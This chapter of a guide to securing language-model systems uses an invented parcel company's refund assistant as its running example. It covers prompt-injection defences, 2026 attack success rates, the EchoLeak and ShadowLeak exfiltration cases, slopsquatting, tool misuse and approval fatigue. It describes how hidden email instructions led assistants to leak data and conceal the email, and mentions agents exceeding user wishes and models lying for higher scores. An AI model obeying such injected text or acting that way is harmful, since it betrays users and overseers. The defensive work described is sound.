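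OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to find attacks it could train its models to resist. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models already scored near the maximum on the usual robustness tests, so those tests could no longer show which weaknesses remained. More attacks don't always make better training material, because a collection of thousands may consist mostly of one attack in different words. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which agents trained on a larger set of attacks became easier to hijack.

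**Marking untrusted text.** The template can put the email between tags, or alter its appearance throughout, and tell the model that everything marked this way is data. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) reported in the Microsoft paper *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that such marking cut the success rate of their attacks from over 50% to below 2%. This defence takes the least work, and the parcel company can add it in an afternoon. It adds a few tokens to the prompt, and heavier alterations can confuse weaker models. The model may still disregard the markings, because they are only more tokens.

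**Detecting attacks.** A classifier, a separate program that labels text as suspicious or harmless, can check each email or tool result before the model acts on it. Anthropic's version, which it calls probes, cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 4.11% in one coding test. In a test where the model operated a computer through its screen, the rate fell only from 7.14% to 5.11%, but attacks succeeded in eight scenarios with the probes and seven without them.

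David C warns particularly against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Batzolis and colleagues treat input validation as a separate stage, partly because attackers can probe a filter until they work out its rules.

The main drawback of a detector is false alarms. Suppose the company receives 10,000 emails a day and ten contain an attack. A detector that catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would also block about 100 emails from honest customers.

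**Keeping untrusted text away from decisions.** *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted documents and extracts values such as a name or date, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values against fixed rules before any tool call. The protection comes from this design and doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

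At the parcel company, a model without tools could read each email and fill in a form with a parcel number and a type of complaint chosen from a list. Ordinary code would look up the parcel and decide on the refund. An instruction hidden in the email could not be passed on, because the form has no field for it. If somebody later added a free-text field and let a second model read it, hidden instructions could reach that model. The design also doesn't catch false claims, such as a customer reporting an intact vase as broken.

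### What the 2026 tests measured

Injection results depend heavily on what the model was doing and how many attempts the attacker had. The table combines Anthropic's July system card with figures from the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat. The December results come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

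| Model and month | Setting | Attempts | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface | Up to 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 in each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 scenarios |
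| Claude Opus 5, July | Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 in each | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25%, 1 scenario |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 in each | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan's early 2026 benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Gray Swan's early 2026 benchmark | Up to 15 | 20.0% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | Gray Swan's tracker | Up to 15 | 2.3% | – |
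| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December | Gray Swan's tracker | Up to 15 | 64.7% | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, December | Gray Swan's tracker | Up to 15 | 94.3% | – |

The difference between models is the most useful finding for a company choosing one. Kimi and Nemotron are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and iAfrica reports that such models generally did worse. If the parcel company ran one on its own servers to keep customers' messages in-house, it might be much more vulnerable to prompt injection.

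Newer models aren't always more resistant to attacks. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 29.7% of attempts. The rate for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was 5.9% in the May system card, according to VentureBeat.

Comparing laboratories is harder. OpenAI publishes a robustness score, on which higher is better. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covered only one setting, with attacks OpenAI already knew. Even Gray Swan's two sets of results may not be comparable, since its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to a second version of its injection benchmark. Gray Swan funds the tracker itself, but it isn't fully independent. Anthropic uses Gray Swan's attack software, and Gray Swan developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia, whose own model came last.

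Some test conditions favour the attacker, and others favour the model. Anthropic points out that its simulated attackers could practise on the test scenarios, while real attackers usually don't know the system they face and risk discovery with each attempt. In the coding test, however, the attacking program had practised on earlier models, not on Opus 5 itself.

The 0% browser result comes from a setting called auto mode, which combines probes on incoming text with a check on the model's tool calls. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but if those were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, up to 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

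A later case shows how an attack success rate of zero can mislead. An outside firm tested auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and recorded a rate of 0.00%. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that Rehberger's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. The two figures can both be correct, because Rehberger found a scenario that wasn't among the firm's 72.

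### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker can make repeated attempts, so a low success rate per attempt can still add up to a high overall risk. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.4%. With ten attempts, it is already about 40%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and measured success rates fall below this calculation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, whereas independent attempts would have given 38% and 99%.

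The gap arises because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeed in five of 100 scenarios and never in the other 95, an attacker who picks one scenario at random has a 5% chance of success, whether they make one attempt on it or 100. Real systems fall between this extreme and full independence between attempts. In Anthropic's computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. For the parcel company, finding and removing the one weak situation would help more than a small improvement everywhere.

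Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, with several kinds of attack, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of them broke a model's defences. If skill and choice of target made no difference, anyone who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one success. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any. Some of the others probably gave up early, but people clearly didn't all have the same chance of success with each message.

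However, an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so the tenth may have a better chance than the first. David C recommends logging and investigating failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. For example, a run of rejected refund requests from new email addresses could be the first sign of an attack.

The chance of at least one success also doesn't account for what happens afterwards. Once an attacker finds an email that works, they can stop searching and reuse it. If it worked 60% of the time and the attacker used it to claim refunds for 100 different parcels, the company would pay around 60 refunds, or as much as €12,000 at €200 each. A daily cap on the assistant's total payouts would limit the losses to an amount the company had chosen.

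## What can go wrong in the response and in what is done with it?

The harm a model's response can do depends on how it is used. If the parcel assistant wrongly writes "refund €200", a customer who reads it may expect the money, and payment software that receives it as a request may send the money, but the same words in a test log do nothing. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team allows for these differences in use. The same model could help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and the second use is far riskier. The team therefore starts from the harm a product could do in the real world and works backwards to its possible causes. It plays ordinary users as well as attackers, because both can make a system fail.

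### A person believes it

Language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so the wording gives readers little warning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by guessing than by declining to answer. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a set of short factual questions. Ranked by correct answers, the older model, o4-mini, comes first, with 24% against 22% for GPT-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got only 26% wrong because it declined to answer the other 52%.

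For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Errors were therefore common in products people were already using for information. The figures don't predict the error rate of the parcel company's assistant, because the answers date from mid-2025 and news changes faster than the company's refund rules.

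A false answer does more damage when people rely on it without checking. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Experts can be overconfident too. In an experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. That assistant is now very old, but because users' confidence can differ so much from the quality of their work, there is reason to test the people using a system as well as the model.

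A company may have to pay for its chatbot's false answers. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's rules did not allow. The reply linked to a page with the correct rule, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him damages. It saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. A link to the source therefore may not protect the company or the customer.

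A better control for the parcel company is to answer questions about compensation with fixed text that an employee has approved. The model would only choose which text to send. It could still choose the wrong one, but it couldn't invent a payment of €50. An output filter could also search free-form replies for sums of money and hold back any reply whose sums don't match the company's rules. That would catch "we'll pay you €50" but probably miss "we'll cover whatever it cost you".

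### A browser displays it

Browsers treat some text as instructions to format a page, load a picture or run a script. If the company's website inserts a response into the page unchanged, a script in the response could run with the customer's login. The standard protection is escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning to the browser with codes for displaying them. The customer then sees the script as text, and it doesn't run. Escaping and parameterised database queries are both reliable because browsers and databases, unlike the model, have a separate way of handling text purely as text.

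Most chat applications don't escape everything, because their makers want bold type, links and pictures. Links and pictures can leak data even when scripts are blocked, because a web address can contain extra text and a browser sends the whole address to the site it names. Microsoft (2025) describes how an injected instruction can make a model put private data into such an address. A link leaks the data only if the user clicks it, while a picture leaks the data as soon as the browser tries to load it.

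### EchoLeak: one email, several weaknesses

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using emails and files they are allowed to open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) and reported it privately. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public accounts but do not reproduce it.

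The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't need to click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could add the email to the model's context along with internal documents. The model then followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. When the chat window tried to load the image, it sent the details out. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

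Several safeguards should have prevented this, and each had a gap. The stages in the table are inferred from Reddy and Gujral's account.

| Weakness | Stage where it was introduced | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot could combine outsiders' emails with internal files | Business design | Keep outside emails out of answers about internal matters |
| The model could follow instructions in a retrieved email | Training | None that is complete |
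| The filter for injected instructions missed a politely worded one | Training and testing of the filter | More varied tests, which still can't cover every wording |
| The filter for outside links missed one way of writing them | Testing and deployment | Allow only listed kinds of link and remove the rest |
| The chat window loaded pictures automatically | Business design | Show no outside pictures |
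| An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request | Testing and deployment | Check what each approved service can be made to do |

The attack entered through the assembled prompt, and the harm occurred at the response, when the browser loaded the picture. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, so customers didn't have to install anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly also added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications and began removing certain links and embedded images from incoming material. These changes limit what reaches the model and how data can leave, but they would not enable the model to distinguish instructions from quoted text.

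Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while NVD gave it 7.5. Their detailed ratings, reproduced by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, differ on two points. Microsoft judged that the flaw affected resources beyond the vulnerable component and allowed limited tampering, while NVD judged that it did neither. They agreed that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

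The same record classifies EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise output before another component uses it. That could describe the unfiltered email passing into the model or the unfiltered answer passing into the browser. A company that read only the category might therefore check only one of the two.

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It prefers deterministic defences, and aims to design products so that a successful injection does customers no harm. But a deterministic defence only stops the attacks it covers. EchoLeak got past both the link filter and the list of approved sites because these fixed rules didn't cover every route. A simpler rule can be stronger because it has fewer exceptions to get wrong. When Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, had a similar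 leak, Amazon stopped displaying links altogether, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). Users lost a convenience as a result.

Leaks of this kind recur. *Trust No AI* describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, found in February 2024, that let attackers hide inbox data in a clickable link. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records another disclosure flaw in Copilot that the company says it has fully fixed. By July 2026, Willison had collected 45 posts on attacks that extract data through chatbots, including one on a flaw in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages.

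Controls in the browser also can't stop a leak that bypasses the browser. In ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, an email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit an attacker's address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not record it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. The parcel company would need to restrict outgoing requests wherever its software can make them.

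### A program runs it

Suppose an engineer at the parcel company asks a coding assistant for a script that prints address labels, and the script tries to install a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails. But if an attacker has already published malicious code under the invented name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the engineer's computer. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

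In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models programming tasks based on questions from a programmers' forum and on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of these were missing from the official collections. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

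Package names that a model invents repeatedly are the most useful to an attacker. The team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker can ask a model many ordinary programming questions, note which invented names recur, publish malware under those names and wait for someone to install it. This requires no access to the model's training or to the victim's computer.

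The published rates don't directly measure how often installations fail or are dangerous. Only 7% of the output contained an explicit installation command, so the team also asked each model which packages its code or the task would need. These questions imitate a programmer asking for help after an error, but not every programmer would ask or install everything on the list.

Newer models still invent package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) describes giving the same tasks in April 2026 to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. These figures come from the paper's fourth version, which lowered the rates reported in earlier versions by about a fifth.

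Churilov concludes that the newer models match the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough, because he took package names from the code and installation commands, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models for lists. His evidence that open models have caught up comes only from DeepSeek. The tasks had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

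The same 104 invented package names appeared in the output of all five models, so an attacker who registered one might reach users of several providers, though the package collections reserve or prohibit some of these names. Of 2,282 invented names, only 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Most of the other registered packages were not examined, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. Slopsquatting therefore looks possible and cheap but not yet widespread.

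Checking that a package exists is a poor defence, because a successful attacker will already have published it. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the package names they flagged already belonged to low-quality imitations of well-known packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) restricts which package names a model can use as it generates code. This can prevent invented names, but safety still depends on who decides which real packages are acceptable.

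Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned a DeepSeek coding model on valid examples, which cut its rate of invented package names from 16.1% to 2.7% but also lowered its success rate on a standard programming test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Giving the unmodified model a list of relevant real packages with each question lowered the rate of invented names only to 12.2%. For the parcel company, an approved list of packages is a more dependable control because it applies no matter what name the model produces.

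Code can be dangerous even when every package in it is genuine. In one of the operations Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, testers got a system to write a script that called the system's internal functions. The system ran the script, which extracted users' private data. A sandbox limits such damage by running generated code where it can't reach customer records, passwords or the internet, but it doesn't check whether the code is correct. A script that prints the wrong postcode on every address label would run without error in a sandbox, and parcels sent with those labels would go astray.

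### A tool acts on it

When a response is a tool call, a mistake in it can be carried out without anyone reading it. The more the tool permits, the more harm a mistake can do. Earlier cases, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, happened without an attacker, but an attacker can exploit the same permissions. In Microsoft's example, an attacker tricks an assistant that can send email into sending malicious links to its user's colleagues. The messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they would come from the user's account.

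Some harmful calls are correctly formatted. If a customer discusses two parcels, the assistant might request a refund for the one that arrived safely. A fixed format that requires a parcel number and an amount in set fields would accept this request. It would reject "refund the customer generously" or a request with a missing number. It also makes further checks easier because each value is in a known place. The payment software could then compare the amount with the parcel's declared value and the claim with the driver's report.

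The assistant may also repeat an action by mistake. If a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the assistant may request the refund again, and the customer is paid twice. Payment systems commonly prevent this by giving each claim a reference number and refusing to pay the same number twice. The company's software should create the number, since the model might write a new one on the second attempt.

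Transaction limits, such as the daily cap on payouts, restrict how much money can be lost when these checks fail. But an attacker can use up the daily cap with false claims in the morning, and honest customers then have to wait until the next day. A separate limit for each customer makes this harder. Once payouts reach the daily cap, the assistant should pass further claims to staff instead of rejecting them.

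Human approval can catch mistakes that fixed rules miss, because a person can notice that a story makes no sense. Microsoft relies on it where it can't otherwise detect or prevent the harm. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. But approval takes time. If 5% of the parcel company's 10,000 daily conversations led to a refund and each review took 30 seconds, reviewing them would take more than four hours a day. If one of those 500 refunds was fraudulent, a reviewer who approved them all without reading them would make only one mistake.

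Under those conditions people tend to stop reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. The best large-scale evidence comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which were often false alarms, but past fewer than a quarter of warnings about malware and fraudulent sites. Users also dismissed the most common certificate warnings faster than the rare ones. People evidently can heed warnings, but they do so less when the warnings are frequent and seldom matter.

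Approvals for AI agents seem to follow the same pattern. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but the company cited fatigue as a reason to automate some of the decisions. Its automated checker missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic had earlier found that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, because actions that couldn't do harm outside the sandbox no longer needed approval.

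The parcel company could likewise let software approve refunds that match the driver's report and send only the exceptions to a person. The reviewer should see the tracking record and the customer's own words. If the reviewer sees only the assistant's summary, a planted instruction that misled the assistant may mislead the reviewer too. The company could also add a few fake claims to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject.

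Approval also covers only what the person saw at the time. In a separate guide for developers, Microsoft (2025) warns that a tool may change after a user has approved it and start doing things that aren't in its description, such as sending data elsewhere. A company should therefore tie approval to a specific version of a tool and ask again when the tool changes.

### Stopping a failure without repairing its cause

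A wrongful refund could begin with a backdoor in the training data, a careless edit to the system prompt, an outdated help page or a customer's hidden instruction. In each case, the payment software receives a request to pay money for a parcel. If it checks the request against the tracking record, it can refuse the payment whatever the cause. This check can also stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided they depend on that payment. It does not protect against harm that doesn't depend on a payment, such as the theft of the model's weights or of customers' addresses from a log.

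Blocking a request in the software doesn't fix what caused it. If an outdated help page offers €50 for late parcels, the payment check may block every refund based on it, but the assistant will keep promising customers the money. A control on actions also can't correct a wrong answer. When the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she has no claim, it never requests a refund, so the payment software has nothing to check.

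An unrepaired cause also gives the control more wrongful requests to stop. Suppose the control stops 95% of them. At 20 a day, one gets through. If a poisoned help page raises the number to 400, 20 get through, even though the control works as well as before. A sudden rise in blocked requests is therefore a reason to look for the cause.

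## How is a map drawn for one system, and how is it taught?

To see which weaknesses its payment checks and other controls leave uncovered, the parcel company needs to put its whole system on one map.

### Drawing the map

The company starts by dividing the seven stages between itself and its suppliers. If it uses a hosted model without fine-tuning, the provider controls the data and training, and the provider and the company share testing and deployment. The company controls the rest, although outsiders write part of each prompt.

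Next, the company notes what passes between the parties. The provider sends responses, documentation and perhaps notice of model changes, while the company sends every assembled prompt, including customers' addresses. These exchanges raise contract questions, such as how long the provider keeps prompts and how much warning it gives before retiring a model. The courier belongs on the map too, because the payment software relies on its tracking records. If a dishonest driver reported damage to a parcel that arrived intact, the software would approve the refund.

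For each weakness, the company then records where it is introduced, exposed and mitigated. In the table below, "exposed" means the stage at which the harm occurs, not the stage at which staff would first notice the problem. Each entry also needs an owner, one person with the authority to make the change or press a supplier for it. Many of the entries come from threat modelling at the design stage, and more can be drawn from incidents at other companies.

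Finally, the company ranks the entries by how easily someone could trigger them, how much harm they would cause and how much the company could do about them. The order below is a judgement about an invented company.

| Rank | Weakness | Introduced | Exposed | Mitigated | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lookup tool returns any customer's parcel | Business design | Response | Business design: limit the tool to the logged-in customer's parcels | Database engineer |
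| 2 | An instruction hidden in an email can lead to a refund | Business design; training (provider) | Response | Business design: lower the refund limit. Response: check the tracking record | Payments engineer |
| 3 | The refund tool keeps no record of earlier payments | Business design | Response | Response: refuse a second refund for the same parcel | Payments engineer |
| 4 | The web page's code contains the provider's API key | Testing and deployment | Testing and deployment | Testing and deployment: replace the key and keep the new one on the company's server | Web developer |
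| 5 | The chat window loads pictures from outside sites | Business design | Response | Response: show no outside pictures | Web developer |
| 6 | Every employee can search the conversation logs | Testing and deployment | Testing and deployment | Testing and deployment: restrict access and delete old logs | Data protection officer |
| 7 | An outdated help page promises compensation | Assembled prompt | Response | Assembled prompt: remove the page from the search index | Head of customer service |
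| 8 | Staff can change the system prompt without testing it | Prompt engineering | Response | Testing and deployment: repeat the test conversations before each change goes live | Assistant's developer |
| 9 | The provider changes the model without changing its name | Testing and deployment (provider) | Response | Testing and deployment: request a fixed version and test before switching | Assistant's developer |
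| 10 | The model has a backdoor from poisoned training data | Data (provider) | Response | Data (provider): screen the sources. Response: check every refund | Purchasing manager |

The lookup tool comes first because any customer could trigger the leak just by asking, and the company can't take back an address once someone has read it. The backdoor comes last even though it could do serious harm, because the company can't inspect the training data and the payment checks already limit part of the damage. A provider drawing its own map would put poisoned data much higher.

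Eight of the ten weaknesses cause harm at the response stage, but none of them starts there. If the company recorded only where it noticed problems, it might keep adding output filters without fixing the lookup tool.

Some placements are debatable. The help page, for example, has no obvious stage because the model never trains on it. The map puts it at the assembled prompt, where it first reaches the model, but an employee neglected it long before that. Whichever stage the company chooses, the head of customer service still has to remove the page.

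### Ranking one weakness in numbers

The second entry shows how a company might estimate a loss. All the figures here are invented. Suppose the company receives 10,000 emails a month, 0.1% of them contain a hostile instruction, and 5% of those instructions succeed. Each success costs €200, the refund limit. The expected loss is:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × €200 = €100 a month

Better filtering that halved the success rate would reduce the loss to €50. Cutting the refund limit to €50 would reduce it to €25, because each success would cost a quarter as much.

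The lower limit also costs money. Suppose 200 honest customers a month claim more than €50, and an employee needs three minutes to review each claim. The reviews take ten hours, which costs €200 at €20 an hour. The company would spend €200 to save €75, so on these figures it should keep the higher limit.

The answer changes if the attacker adapts. At a 5% success rate, an attacker needs an average of 20 hostile emails, or about two months, to succeed once, and can then reuse the wording that worked. If they send 200 more emails the following month and half succeed, the company loses €20,000, or €5,000 with a €50 limit.

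Halving the original success rate would delay the first success to about four months on average, but it might not help much after that, because the attacker would already have an email that gets past the filter. The lower limit would still reduce each loss, although the attacker could respond with more claims unless the company also capped total payouts.

This weakness ranks second in the table because a single bad month could cost as much as 200 ordinary ones. It would rank near the bottom on the €100 estimate alone. The inputs are also uncertain, because the company can count only the hostile emails it recognises.

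RAND ranks controls instead of weaknesses. Its researchers took threats from one list published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) and another by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. They used a weighted sum of the threats to estimate which controls could reduce risk the most, and listed the controls for each stage in that order. They offer this order as a starting point, since each organisation faces different threats and already has some controls in place. The parcel company could use it to check for missing controls, but a general ranking can't account for the company's own refund limit.

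### How Microsoft records a finding

A map drawn in a meeting contains guesses, and testing can show which ones are right. Microsoft's red team records each finding under five headings: the system, the actor whose behaviour the testers imitate, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. Under techniques, the testers also write down the steps needed to repeat the attack. Where they can, they label the techniques with entries from MITRE's ATLAS or ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

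The table applies the format to the refund email and to three cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe.

| Case | System | Actor | Technique | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund email (invented) | Assistant with a mailbox and refund tool | Dishonest customer | Instruction hidden in an email | Text from a stranger can lead to a payment | Loss of up to €200 |
| Text in a picture | Model that reads pictures and text | Hostile user | Harmful request written on a picture | Insufficient safety training | Illegal content |
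| Malicious video | Video-processing application | Hostile user | Specially made video file | Outdated component that could be made to contact internal systems | Unauthorised access |
| Secretary and boss | Picture generator | Ordinary user | Prompts that don't mention gender | Biased model | Pictures that reinforce stereotypes |

The actor in the last case intends no harm, so the format works for accidents as well as attacks. The testers sent each prompt to the picture generator 50 times and labelled the results by hand, because one picture of a male boss would have shown little. In the first Microsoft case, the model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the testers wrote them on a picture. Testing only typed prompts would have made the model look much safer than it was.

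The format doesn't record an owner or the stage at which the weakness entered, so a company adding a finding to its map has to fill in both itself. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the remedies. One finding may need several remedies. For the video application, the product team updated the faulty component and isolated it from the network.

### What the team learned from 100 products

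By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. One of its main lessons is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Researchers often study attacks that use a model's internal calculations to find the most damaging input, but these need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial services don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a phishing detector. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping pictures and stretching logos.

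Many serious weaknesses also lie outside the model. In one case the paper cites, researchers could reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing token lengths in network traffic, a weakness that no change to the model's training would have fixed.

A more capable model can be easier to attack in some ways. Large models can often decode base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, so an attacker can hide instructions in it. A smaller model may be unable to decode them. If the parcel company upgrades its model, an attack that failed on the old model may work on the new one.

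Microsoft built a free tool, PyRIT, that generates variations of an attack, runs them and scores the answers. Repeating an attack many times shows how often it succeeds. But people still have to decide which harms matter. Microsoft's team also brought in specialists to judge answers that neither its own staff nor a model could, such as those about medicine. At the parcel company, a program could send thousands of false claims, but someone from customer service would be better at judging whether a reply would mislead a customer.

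The team expects that security work will never be finished, so it aims to make attacks cost more than attackers gain from them. One method is to alternate testing and repair until a wide range of attacks fail, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models. Repairs can introduce new weaknesses, which is another reason to test again.

These lessons come from one company's experience. The paper doesn't report how often each technique succeeded or compare the team's approach with another. The team's operations also predate many of the agents companies now use.

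### What a guide and a certificate teach about the lifecycle

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) gives RAND's practical steps for reducing the risks most relevant to a system. It is not meant to replace expert or legal advice. Its lifecycle starts with design, and its tables list what to do at each stage, which threats each control addresses and why it matters. An engineer could work through the tables for a real system.

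In the exam objectives for its SecAI+ certificate, CompTIA (2025), an American organisation that certifies computing professionals, starts the AI lifecycle earlier, with the "business use case". It expects candidates to consider whether the use case fits the company's aims. The remaining stages are data collection, data preparation, developing or choosing a model, evaluation, deployment, validation, monitoring and maintenance, and feedback and iteration. Unlike RAND's guide, the list doesn't cover retirement.

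The exam also covers prompts, but not as a lifecycle stage. It lists system prompts and templates under basic AI concepts, and prompt firewalls, which filter what reaches the model, under security controls. The certificate therefore has the same gap as the published maps that begin with a business decision. A candidate could learn both subjects without learning how a decision about refunds makes a hidden instruction dangerous.

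Securing AI systems makes up 40% of the exam, and basic concepts make up 17%. The lifecycle is one of three objectives within basic concepts. If the three carry equal weight, the lifecycle accounts for about 6% of the exam, or three or four questions out of 60.

Another objective requires candidates to analyse evidence of an attack and suggest controls. Its list of attacks includes hallucinations, excessive agency (giving a system too much power to act) and overreliance by users. All three can cause harm without an attacker, so a candidate who memorises the list might look for an intruder when the assistant invents a €50 payment.

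CompTIA launched the exam on 17 February 2026. Candidates have 60 minutes for up to 60 questions, some of them practical tasks. That is enough time to recognise a weakness or choose a control, but hardly enough to map an unfamiliar system. CompTIA recommends three to four years of experience in computing, including at least two in security. The parcel company's payments engineer might meet that standard, but the manager who decides what the assistant may refund probably wouldn't.

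### Do public exercises begin only at the prompt?

Most well-known public exercises do begin there. In 2023, visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON typed prompts into language models from several companies and tried to get harmful or false answers. Majumdar and colleagues call it the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. In UNESCO's 2025 playbook for organisations running their own red-teaming exercises, participants also test generative models with prompts. Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, describe red teaming in general as people interacting with a system to make it produce undesired outcomes. This definition assumes that the system already exists.

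This is because anyone can type a prompt, while a provider is unlikely to let strangers into its training data or planning meetings. Professional testers have more access and can start elsewhere. In Microsoft's video case, the testers began by scanning the services the application used, then uploaded a file.

Of ten weaknesses on the parcel company's map, a prompt-only exercise could find about half. By writing chat messages and emails, participants could discover the open lookup tool, the hidden-instruction problem, the missing record of payments, the outside pictures and the outdated help page. They would be unlikely to find the exposed API key, the open logs, the untested prompt changes, the unannounced model updates or the backdoor.

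### The case against testing only the model

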